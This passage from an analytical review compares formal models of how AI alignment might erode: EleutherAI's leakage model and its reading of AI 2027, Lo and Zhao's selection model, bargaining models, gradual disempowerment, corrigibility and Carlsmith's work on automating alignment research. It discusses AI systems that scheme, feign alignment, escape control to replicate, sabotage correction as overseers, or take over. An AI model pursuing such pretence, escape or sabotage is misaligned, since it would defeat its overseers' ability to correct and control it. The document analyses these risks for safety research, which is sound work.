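These thresholds are less reliable than the 10% line. EleutherAI considers its model valid only while cooperative labour greatly outnumbers uncooperative labour, and sees no meaningful difference between a very high uncooperative share and full takeover. A large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one directly, or become too large for it to correct. People who saw such a pool might also move resources from AI development to safety. The fold occurs at an uncooperative share of about 0.56, which is already outside the range where the equations are credible, and the edge at 0.935 is even further outside it. The calculation shows what the published equations imply and that small parameter changes matter, but it does not show the level at which a real AI workforce would tip.

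The fold also depends on δ, the fraction of caught labour that fixes destroy rather than redirect. EleutherAI varied δ from 0 to 1 and found little effect on its published results. In the steady-state equation, the resting share also changes only moderately, from 0.19 to 0.35. But if fixes redirect all the labour they catch, there is no fold, and the uncooperative share rises continuously until it reaches 1 when leakage is 0.19. A fold appears once fixes destroy more than about a third of the labour they catch. If they destroy all of it, an entirely uncooperative workforce never recovers without people, because nothing turns its labour back into cooperative labour.

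### Does the falling human share cause a jump?

The same equations can answer this directly. Suppose human labour grew in step with AI labour, so that h stayed constant long enough for the share to settle. The resting uncooperative share would then be:

| Human labour relative to AI labour | With leakage of 0.062 | With leakage of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
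| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

At the central leakage value, there is no threshold in the human share. Withdrawing people raises the uncooperative share fivefold, but the rise is smooth and restoring them would reverse it. To keep the uncooperative share below 10%, human labour would have to stay above about 36% of AI labour. This is consistent with EleutherAI's finding that human inputs do not affect the long-run outcome, because that finding assumes that the human workforce does not grow. A human workforce that kept pace with AI would affect the outcome a great deal, but it would have to double every five months.

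At a leakage of 0.10, which is above the fold, withdrawing people leads to full takeover, but the loss is continuous, though steep. A jump does occur if leakage is in a narrow band just above 0.080. At 0.082, for example, the uncooperative share rises gradually to about 0.57, then jumps to about 0.95 when human labour falls to roughly a thousandth of AI labour. By then the system has been failing for years by any reasonable standard.

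In this model, the shrinking human share removes protection against other changes. Increasing leakage from 0.062 to 0.10 raises the resting share by 0.05 at parity and by 0.75 without people.

### AI 2027 as a sudden rise in leakage

EleutherAI uses its equations to interpret *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. The company's Agent-3 system is sometimes dishonest but does not work against its developers. Agent-3 then helps to supervise the training of Agent-4, which does work against them and plans to align its successor to itself. This shift from a sometimes dishonest system to one that works against its developers takes four to six months, during which effective AI labour grows about sevenfold.

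With constant leakage, the model cannot produce such a sudden change. EleutherAI therefore raises leakage to 0.9 when Agent-4 arrives, meaning that 90% of the effort cooperative systems put into reproducing themselves produces uncooperative labour. The uncooperative share is about 25% when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, and nearly 100% when there is a hundred times as much. The new leakage is eleven times the level at which the fold occurs in the steady-state calculation. The human share of labour falls throughout, but the collapse comes from a capability advance that makes alignment much harder. A widening capability gap would produce this kind of threshold.

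In the scenario's more hopeful ending, OpenBrain returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, brings in more safety researchers and slows down. EleutherAI estimates that with leakage at 0.9, developers would need to make both monitoring and fixing about 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. The scenario's slowdown gives them about ten times as long for each unit of AI growth. EleutherAI also infers from the text a tenfold increase in safety effort, which would multiply results by about three if returns grow with the square root of effort. Together, the extra time and effort would provide close to the required 30-fold improvement.

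EleutherAI calls this agreement surprising and does not rely on it. *AI 2027* never states a leakage rate, and 0.8 or 0.99 would give a very different answer. The scenario also ends with an alignment breakthrough, which would itself reduce leakage, and the model cannot estimate what such a breakthrough would require. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*. The disagreement matters because a constant leakage of 0.062 leaves a stable state at 25%, but raising leakage by less than a third would remove that state.

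### A model in which alignment declines smoothly

The main alignment equation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, described earlier, has no such threshold. Alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm), which falls smoothly as human verification time T shrinks or as the pressure ηΔm from the verification gap grows.

The paper illustrates the equation with three policies. Alignment eventually declines if T stays at 0.1 while the gap widens, and stays higher if T is 0.5 throughout. The third policy starts with T at 0.1 and raises it once the gap reaches 0.40. This late response still works, because alignment then recovers towards the higher path, although it is lower in the meantime.

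The paper also models the loss of human expertise, which could in principle create a threshold. In the simplified version, the stock of experience settles at (Tm + Ts)/d, where Tm is time spent on routine work, Ts is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Automation reduces Tm, so experience falls, verification becomes more expensive, and the gap widens. But lower alignment does not reduce experience or speed up automation in the model, so there is no feedback loop, and each quantity still has a single resting value.

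Even so, the paper describes two basins, a "Hollow Economy" and an "Augmented Economy", separated by a critical level of alignment. This level is an economic break-even point, below which an additional AI agent uses up more resources through misaligned, unchecked work than it contributes through checked work. If the break-even level is 0.60 and ηΔm is 0.05, alignment falls below it when T drops below 0.075. But alignment changes very little around that point, and raising T again reverses the decline. A real basin would need a further mechanism, such as misaligned systems weakening the institutions responsible for verification. The paper leaves the full formal treatment of these extensions to a later version.

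An earlier equation in the same paper does contain a threshold. There, pressure from the gap removes a fixed amount of alignment however much is left, and safety work adds a fixed amount:

dτ/dt = Φ + A₀ − ηΔm

Φ is the effect of deliberate safety work, and A₀ is the alignment that systems inherit from human-made data. If Φ + A₀ is slightly larger than ηΔm, alignment τ rises to its maximum of 1. If it is slightly smaller, alignment falls to 0. With a shortfall of 0.01 per year, the fall from 0.5 takes 50 years. There is no hysteresis, since reversing the small change sends alignment back up. The main equation has no such sharp divide because its drift term shrinks as alignment runs out and its maintenance term grows when there is more to restore. The absence of a threshold is therefore partly a result of how the paper's argument was simplified.

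### Who does the correcting

As in the earlier maps, the most important difference between the models is whether correction depends on aligned AI. People supply T in the economic model, but in EleutherAI's model, cooperative AI systems eventually build nearly all the monitors.

Changing this one assumption in the economic model creates a threshold. Suppose AI systems do the verifying and contribute only to the extent that they are aligned, so that T becomes Tτ. Alignment then settles at 1 − ηΔm/T and reaches zero when T falls to ηΔm. If correction depends on alignment twice, so that T becomes Tτ², a fold appears at T = 4ηΔm. With ηΔm at 0.05, the three versions give:

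| Correction effort T | People verify | Aligned AI verifies | Correction depends on alignment twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is closest to EleutherAI's equations. Cooperative labour is needed to build the monitors and to replace the uncooperative work that fixes destroy. This is why the fold disappears from EleutherAI's model when fixes redirect all the work they catch.

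In the reverse test, the fixed fraction in EleutherAI's model stays at today's 28% regardless of cooperative labour. Without people, the uncooperative share would then settle at 0.16 at the central leakage, 0.31 at twice that leakage and 0.54 at four times. It would rise continuously with leakage, with no fold and no stable state at 1.

Reliance on AI for correction is thus necessary but not sufficient for a fold in these two models. In the earlier map with AI-assisted correction, one such dependence was enough because training added the same amount of new error in every generation. Here, new error comes from cooperative labour going wrong, so it declines as cooperative labour does. The loss is abrupt only if correction weakens faster than new error declines.

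The plans that AI developers and researchers discuss are closer to EleutherAI's assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next, and people delegate more of the research each time. The first agent must not be scheming, and the hope is that small capability steps will keep each new problem within the previous agent's reach. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* shows that AI systems can already do some of this repair work. However, the faults in that study were known in advance, and the paper's list of remaining problems includes failures that are rare, new or visible only over days of work. This kind of correction would depend on aligned AI, although independent tests of the results could reduce that dependence.

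Alignment can be lost abruptly even when only people can restore AI systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds a threshold in this case, because alignment survives only if people direct their help accurately enough at the aligned systems.

Markets might provide some correction without people's attention or aligned AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to an unauthorised task. As agents divert more, computing power for useful work becomes scarcer and earns a higher return, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that all people share, and that loss reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agent's reward. Market discipline therefore weakens as the problem grows, much as AI-assisted correction does. Pinter asked leading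 AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, "for now". Those values are weaker evidence than EleutherAI's calibration, which starts from observed misbehaviour. Even so, Johnston writes in the companion post that he does not put much weight on his own model's outputs as predictions.

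## Can alignment survive once AI no longer depends on people?

In the models so far, error falls only when someone or something corrects it or favours sound models. Competition could also keep AI systems aligned if those that benefit people spread faster than those that do not. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao find that this depends on how much AI systems need people's help to recover from failures, and on whether people help the systems that have benefited them.

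### Alignment as insurance

Copies of one model share weights, software and data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them at once. Lo and Zhao call copies that share an inherited policy a *lineage*. In each generation, a copy either provides a service to people (aligned) or puts all its resources into replication (self-directed). After a shared failure, people restore some copies and not others. A lineage of self-directed copies grows fastest when there are no failures but gets little help after one. Some aligned behaviour can therefore benefit a lineage overall, because the help it brings after a failure can outweigh the slower growth.

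The model uses five quantities:

- The *shock probability*, p, is the chance that a shared failure hits the lineage in a given generation.
- The *cost of alignment*, c, is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by serving people.
- The *targeting accuracy*, s, is the probability that people help an aligned copy. They help a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s = 0.5 means that they do not discriminate.
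- *Human restoration capacity*, h_H, is the number of successors that human help adds for each copy it reaches after a failure.
- *Autonomous restoration capacity*, h_A, is the number of successors that each copy has after a failure without human help.

Let f be the aligned share of a lineage's behaviour, and m the number of successors that a self-directed copy has in a normal generation. If people offer help only after failures, the lineage's size is multiplied by

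h_A + (1 − s)h_H + (2s − 1)h_H f

in a generation with a failure, and by m(1 − cf) in a normal one. Growth compounds, so the lineage that eventually outnumbers the others is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + (2s − 1)h_H f] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

More aligned behaviour raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the slope to zero and solving for f gives the best share:

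f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

The first term is the value of alignment as insurance, which is higher when failures are common and service takes few resources. The second subtracts the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, since insurance is worth less to a lineage that can get it without providing service. The third subtracts the lineage's ability to restore itself. If the result is negative, selection favours no aligned behaviour.

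With p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and s = 0.98, the first term is 0.50 and the second is 0.02, so a lineage that cannot restore itself does best with an aligned share of 0.48. If m = 1.5 and h_H = 1, this mixed lineage grows by about 35% per generation in the long run, compared with 33% for a fully aligned lineage and 21% for a fully self-directed one. The self-directed lineage averages more successors per copy each generation (1.43, against 1.38 for the mixed lineage), but it loses 98% of its copies in every failure.

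Dependence on people does not produce this result by itself. If people help all copies equally, the best aligned share is zero, however much AI systems need the help. Aligned behaviour may make the human population larger or more capable, but that benefits every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. In the example, targeting accuracy must exceed 0.74 before selection favours any alignment.

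### Gradual and abrupt loss

As AI systems become better at restoring themselves, the third term grows. The table uses the same numbers as before:

| Autonomous capacity relative to human capacity | Best aligned share if copies act independently | Best aligned share if all copies act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.485 or more | 0 | 0 |

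In the middle column, alignment declines steadily to zero without a jump, as in the transcritical loss described earlier. It disappears while people are still about twice as good as AI systems at restoring those systems. In the paper's own example, where failures are rarer, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection favours zero alignment once autonomous capacity reaches about 0.20 of human capacity, even if people never help the wrong copy.

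The last column comes from an appendix that assumes all copies of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. Such a lineage cannot spread its risk, so either full alignment or none is best. In this example, the best choice switches between the two at a ratio of 0.13. Whether the loss is gradual or abrupt therefore depends on how similarly the copies behave, and copies with identical weights may behave very similarly.

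The best aligned share also jumps when self-reliance takes resources. Suppose a lineage can invest part of its resources in its own restoration, and each unit invested yields ζ units of restoration capacity. Each unit invested in alignment yields (2s − 1)h_H/c units, which is 9.6 in the example if h_H = 1. The best lineage invests nothing in its own restoration and keeps its aligned share of 0.48 when ζ is below 9.6, but its aligned share drops to zero when ζ is above 9.6. It then still uses about 4.8% of its resources to protect itself against failures, but none of that benefits people.

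The best strategy changes abruptly, but a real population would follow slowly because the two strategies grow almost equally fast near the switch. At ζ = 10, self-reliant lineages that start as 1% of the population would need about 2,300 generations to become half of it.

### Two ways human help can run out

The number of AI systems can outgrow the human help available even if the systems get no better at restoring themselves. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, the help available per copy halves each time the AI population doubles. Suppose autonomous capacity starts at 5% of human capacity, where the highest achievable aligned share is 0.43. That share falls to 0.08 after three doublings and to zero after four.

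Whether this loss is permanent depends on whether the AI population can keep growing without people. In one of the paper's simulations it can, and alignment eventually disappears for good. In another, failures repeatedly shrink the population until human help is plentiful again, and alignment returns. Human help is diluted only if helping one copy leaves less for the others. That is true of scarce hardware but not of a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

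People may also stop targeting their help, because judging AI systems takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao model people who make the effort to target their help and people who help indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, the share who target their help always shrinks. If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if a critical mass of people do it.

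In the running example, if people who target do so with an accuracy of 0.98, the best aligned share for a lineage is zero until 51% of people target. It is 0.15 when 60% target and 0.36 when 80% do. More targeting produces more alignment, which makes targeting more rewarding.

This feedback can turn the gradual decline in the table into an abrupt one, although the paper does not draw out this consequence. Suppose everyone targets their help, and the private benefit is worth the effort only while the aligned share is at least 0.20. As AI systems become more self-reliant, the share falls smoothly, reaching 0.20 when autonomous capacity is 0.28 of human capacity. Beyond that point, people who don't bother to target their help do better and become more common, accuracy falls, and alignment collapses to zero. Because of hysteresis, even if autonomous capacity returned to zero, alignment would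 recover only if at least 64% of people were still targeting their help.

### Alignment under control and afterwards

People currently have more direct control, because they decide which systems to deploy and fund. Penalising systems that people judge to be self-directed can make alignment worthwhile, but a harsher penalty isn't always better. People sometimes penalise aligned systems by mistake, and other systems may spend resources on looking aligned or on escaping human control to replicate. In the paper's example, judges err 10% of the time, and alignment uses 10% of a system's resources, pretence 15% and escape 20%. Genuine alignment does best only if the penalty cuts a penalised system's replication by between about 12% and 56%, and above that range pretence does better.

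Human control changes which AI lineages are common, but not which will grow fastest once that control ends. Suppose that people then help AIs whether or not they are aligned, that alignment takes up 5% of resources, and that failures are rare. Over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed lineages falls to about 8% of its starting value. If fully aligned lineages began as 99% of the population, their share would fall to 88% after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

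The aligned share fell slowly at first, which could mislead an observer. In simulations where people still favoured aligned systems after control ended, the average aligned share stayed at or above 0.87 throughout the first human generation. The long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, and the median times to approach them ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 AI generations per human one.

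Control also requires people who can manage without AI. Another appendix treats this independence as insurance against AI failures, just as alignment is insurance for AI systems. The share of independent people that selection favours is the probability of such a failure divided by the disadvantage of being independent. Very reliable AI therefore weakens both protections, because AI systems have less need for people to restore them and people have less reason to keep the skills that control requires.

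### How this differs from a fixed point of training

In the selection model, the population moves towards the best aligned share only because some lineages outgrow others. This makes the best share look like a resting point of the transmission map, but each lineage passes on its own share unchanged, so for a single lineage every share is a fixed point with a multiplier of exactly 1. Selection can't create the best share if no lineage already has it.

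Selection also holds the population near the optimum only very weakly. In the running example, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.38 grows about 0.12% more slowly per generation than one with 0.48, so its relative size takes about 570 generations to halve. A training process that shifted every lineage's values by even 0.01 per generation would normally overwhelm this effect. Values may therefore end up where the transmission map takes them, even though competition pushes them toward the optimum.

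An aligned share of 0.48 means an error of 0.52, so most behaviour is self-directed even when alignment survives. Whether people can survive this depends on how much each kind of behaviour affects them. If a self-directed action harms people as much as an aligned action helps, and AI's influence can grow without limit, the human population eventually declines unless the aligned share exceeds one half.

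When human restoration capacity depends on the size of the human population, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting state. In 52% of them, the aligned share passed the required level of 0.32 within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing afterward. Early failures helped because they slowed the AI population's growth and gave people time to build their restoration capacity. In a separate case, where AI systems cannot restore themselves, the human population cannot shrink to zero because the AI population collapses as its human helpers disappear.

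### Is alignment costly, and are failures common enough?

The model assumes that alignment uses some of an AI system's resources, but customers may pay more for systems that serve them well. If people also reward the systems they favour in normal times, full alignment is best whenever the reward multiplied by 2s − 1 is at least as large as the resources alignment uses. In the example, a reward of about 10.4% of a copy's normal resources is enough, however rare failures are and however well AI systems restore themselves. This is the clearest way for alignment to survive without depending on human repair. However, people must still have something valuable to offer, and customers can reward only the behaviour they can recognise.

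Without such rewards, the outlook is much worse. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 parameter combinations from wide ranges, assuming no self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them and enough for human survival in 2.4%. A reward of 20% raised the survival figure to 36.4%. The ranges are illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes.

The shock probability, p, is particularly uncertain because no one has a record of failures that would destroy a whole lineage unless someone restored it. If people provide only restoration, the aligned share cannot exceed p/c, where c is the cost of alignment. With one such failure in a thousand generations and an alignment cost of 10%, that limit is 1%. Developers keep copies of their models and could often restore them whether or not the models had behaved well, which would further weaken the incentive to stay aligned.

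The assumption of blind selection is hardest to defend for today's systems. Companies choose what to train and deploy, and can change a model's behaviour in one generation, whereas blind selection would need hundreds. This control could help preserve alignment if companies deliberately choose it, or speed up its loss if they follow commercial pressure. The paper acknowledges that human organisations mediate selection and that capable AI systems might anticipate it. Its thresholds are therefore better evidence about incentives than about when alignment might be lost.

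### Bargaining when one side needs nothing

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on shared failures. It models people and AI as bargaining over resources to determine whether people would end up better off than they were before AI. In this model, an AI that does not care about people will give up resources only to get something it needs. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources.

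Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need a fifth of the total to be as well off as before, and trade can provide that share only while θ is below 0.8. Even then, an AI with strong bargaining power may leave them with less. People could also gain leverage if they were able to impose losses on AI, but a fixed loss matters less as the AI becomes more productive.

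The partnership between cells and mitochondria has lasted where cells need them, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary. In the United States, most of the horse and mule population disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals.

When an AI no longer needs people, only its concern for them can sustain the arrangement. Mohseni derives how much weight the AI must give to human welfare if it holds all the bargaining power. With the same fivefold productivity, the required weight is 0.73 when the AI's capability is 5, 0.96 when it is 50 and 0.996 when it is 500. The exact figures depend on the units chosen for welfare. If they are roughly right, a chain could become unsafe even if its values stayed the same, because the tolerable error shrinks as capability grows. The weight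 approaches 1 only if the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to people's needs, and an AI with modest goals might leave people alone.

The paper also finds a tipping point in competition between AI variants. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people, and a misaligned one keeps everything unless monitors catch it. If the monitors come from the AI population, they become less likely to catch misaligned variants as misalignment spreads. Suppose aligned variants give up 20% of their resources, and misaligned ones can expect to lose 50% when all monitors are aligned. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above it. If the expected loss is 25%, the tipping point falls to 20% of the population. If the expected loss is 20% or less, even a few misaligned variants can take over.

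This model can fail at a much lower level of misalignment than the earlier map with AI-assisted correction, where at least half the work was misaligned before a fold. If training also turns 0.1% of aligned variants misaligned in each generation, an assumption that goes beyond the paper, the aligned state disappears in a fold when the expected loss falls to about 22.7%. At that point about 6% of the population is misaligned. Afterwards the population's own monitors are useless, and recovery requires monitors from outside it.

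### When mutual benefit has a stable state

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more optimistic, largely because it assumes that people and AI continue to need each other. People supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI supplies memory, prediction and labour. The paper proves that if self-limitation, governance and penalties for conflict outweigh the reinforcement from mutual benefit, the system has a single equilibrium and approaches it from any starting point. The theorem does not guarantee that people would be well off at that equilibrium.

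Outside that condition, the same equations can contain a fold. In their simplest form, with one variable, they become

dx/dt = S − ax − x³

where S is outside support and a is the amount by which the stabilising forces exceed mutual reinforcement. If a is positive, there is one equilibrium. If a is −1, there are two stable states for any S between −0.385 and 0.385, and one of them vanishes at each end of that range. Chakraborty doesn't work out this case, and notes that the paper gives no complete account of the bifurcations.

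Chakraborty simulated 1,225 combinations of initial levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7.0% in a state of little mutual benefit. High initial AI development was the main cause of domination. In a separate run without governance, an index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320. Excessive governance was almost as bad, at 0.352, because it suppressed useful AI development. These results come from invented parameters, and the model holds constant AI's dependence on people, which Lo and Zhao expect to weaken.

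### Societies that no longer need people

The dependence argument also applies to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because consumers and voters deliberately influence them, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most labour, people lose both their bargaining power as workers and much of the income they spend as consumers.

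People could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other, because economic power brings political influence, which protects further automation. People might at first remain rich while losing influence, and later be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably. The paper describes this process as gradual but effectively irreversible. It gives no equations, so it cannot show whether the feedback is strong enough to create a threshold.

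Lo and Zhao's result about targeting exposes a gap in this argument. An employer who treats workers badly may lose them, so depending on workers gives employers a direct reason to treat them well. The incentive is weaker for pollution, which harms every employer's workforce, because the polluter bears only a small part of the harm. Dependence has therefore always protected some human interests better than others. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies that relied on people still committed atrocities, but they argue that this reliance set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Full automation could remove that limit even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended.

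## Can aligned AI overseers replace the human input that is lost?

If AI systems stop needing people, neither competition nor bargaining gives them much reason to stay aligned. They might stay aligned anyway if each generation deliberately keeps the next one correctable. In the map, AI-assisted correction k would then rise as human input u fell, because a more capable generation would also be a better overseer.

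### The argument for a broad basin

Paul Christiano made the case for this in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers can build an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, and overseers prefer an AI they can correct. Such an AI turns off when someone presses the off button simply because the overseer wants it to.
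2. This takes only a rough knowledge of human preferences. It is easier to predict that people object to being misled than to devise a way of misleading them, and smarter systems predict better.
3. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, distortions included. A corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but it knows that the overseer wants the approximation to improve.
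4. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead towards the same acceptable outcome.

The third step is the claim that the multiplier is at least 1 for an agent that copies its own preferences, because it passes on its whole error, but below 1 for a corrigible agent, because it passes on less error than it has. The second step implies that k grows with capability. Christiano compares a chain of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than along a balance beam, as others imagine.

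A system's values may drift as it becomes more capable, and he expects the system to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy the system's corrigibility. This is why he thinks of failures as discrete events and worries less about slight errors. His optimism is therefore compatible with an abrupt loss of alignment, which would happen once the drift became too large for the system to correct.

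Christiano calls the argument informal and adds several caveats. Some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, so developers need designs that are unlikely to produce those changes. His claim about prediction applies mainly to situations like those in training. The AI's reason for accepting correction also matters. If it accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values can make the two adversaries. Two systems could then have the same measured error and behave identically in tests, although only one is in the basin.

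In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu took up the closely related problem of how to get a model to reveal what it knows. An overseer who cannot learn what the model knows may be unable to tell whether it is misleading them, even if it accurately predicts that they would object.

### Why capability might not strengthen correction

In the essay, Christiano argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI could seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would influence how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it examines. Both positions are hard to test on systems that have not yet reached that higher level of intelligence.

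In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work very well in domains far from their training and become able to reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, can. He predicts that their alignment will not carry over to those domains, though he says he is summarising this view rather than arguing for it. In a follow-up post, he adds that the turn would probably break many of a system's existing alignment properties and that most current research neglects the problem.

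In the map, a sharp left turn would suddenly raise the new error b without a matching rise in k. Suppose b is 0.05 and k is 0.20, just enough for the aligned state to survive without human input. If b rises to 0.06, people must again remove about 2% of the existing error in each generation. A developer that had already disbanded its human overseers might not be able to remove even that much.

The opposite view is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents both cases and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous and how closely supervised AI systems will be. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic. If supervision explains the difference, k may depend on u. AI overseers might do worse once people stop checking them, in which case their performance today would overstate how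 much human input they could replace.

### When overseers share their successors' blind spots

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI overseers could also fail while trying to help. In their programme, agents help to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. They worry that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent is scheming.

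They trace this to tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test on a small, safe model implies about a larger one. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers are not used to looking for. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but here they might come to light only after a misaligned system has been deployed.

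Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but all depend on one unproven assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is initially equally likely to be scheming or sound, that a sound model passes every test, and that a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that lets a scheming model pass them all. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%, and even if AI labour is cheap and plentiful, using it to run more tests of the same kind would not bring the probability below 9%.

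Shared blind spots also limit how far k can replace u. Suppose AI overseers cannot detect a tenth of the new error, or 0.005 per generation, because they have the same faults. For this part of the error k is zero, and only people or independent tools can reduce it. However good the overseers are at everything else, it settles at 0.005/u, which is 0.10 when u is 0.05 and 0.50 when u is 0.01. It builds up slowly, reaching only about 0.09 after twenty generations when u is 0.01, but AI-run audits would not show it.

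A scheming overseer would be worse, because it may sabotage correction. In the map with AI-assisted correction, misaligned overseers merely do not help. If each one instead cancels the work of an aligned one, the correction term becomes kx(1 − 2x), and its maximum falls from k/4 to k/8. Without people, the aligned state then survives only if k is at least 8b, rather than 4b. The fold occurs when a quarter of the work is misaligned, rather than half as in the original map.

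### Carlsmith's conditions for safe delegation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what developers would need to delegate alignment research safely. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term he takes from Jan Leike), an AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would provide a great deal of fast labour for that harder problem.

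People can stay involved under this goal. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. They might watch an automated programme run and step in only when they see a problem. The map would then have a high k and a small u, but the blind-spot calculation suggests that even a small u could matter a great deal.

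Carlsmith sets three conditions. Developers must be able to evaluate the research, they must either prevent scheming or get good and safe research out of systems that scheme, and they must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. He considers it frightening to rely on research from scheming systems. He thinks developers have a real chance of meeting all three conditions but could plausibly fail at any of them.

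Most of the essay is about evaluation. A developer can judge a piece of research by reading it or by examining the process that produced it. Reading may be enough to catch a colleague's honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs, so the author's trustworthiness matters more when a reviewer can check less of the work directly. AI can help reviewers, though Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could judge new string theory research, even with AI systems debating it for them.

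Carlsmith expects some kinds of research to be harder to evaluate than others. The easiest to evaluate is research whose success can be measured with a number, as in much work on AI capabilities. Experimental science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it, and he puts much alignment research in this group. He is most worried about conceptual work, such as threat models and safety arguments, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

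He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, researchers could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent scientific results out of a model's training data and test whether non-experts working with the model can reproduce them. In the map, k would become large first for faults that are easy to check and later for the others.

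A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that the extension would come in time. Revenue and other objective measures eventually show whether capabilities research has worked, and researchers can usually try again if it hasn't. Alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent. Capabilities research could therefore be inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith acknowledges the difference in stakes. He takes some comfort that companies need better evaluation for many commercial purposes, but adds that the solutions might come too late. If the commenter is right, automation would raise b before it raised k.

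### Handing over autonomy one step at a time

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves that, under a strong assumption about incentives, an AI can take on more autonomy without harming its overseer. At each step of a task, the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action only if the AI asks and the person oversees. The underlying model stays fixed.

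The proof assumes that the interests of the two sides fit together in a particular way, known as a Markov potential game. The value of the outcome to each side is then

V(AI) = Φ + A and V(human) = Φ + H

where Φ is a quantity they share, A depends only on what the person does, and H depends only on what the AI does. Suppose the AI stops asking in one situation and is better off as a result. The person's behaviour has not changed, so A has not changed, and the whole gain must come from Φ. The person receives the same gain in Φ, plus any change in H. A second assumption, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that H does not fall when the AI asks less often. The person therefore cannot be worse off. Overman and Bayati extend the result to a sequence of such steps, in which an AI gradually gives up asking wherever it benefits from doing so.

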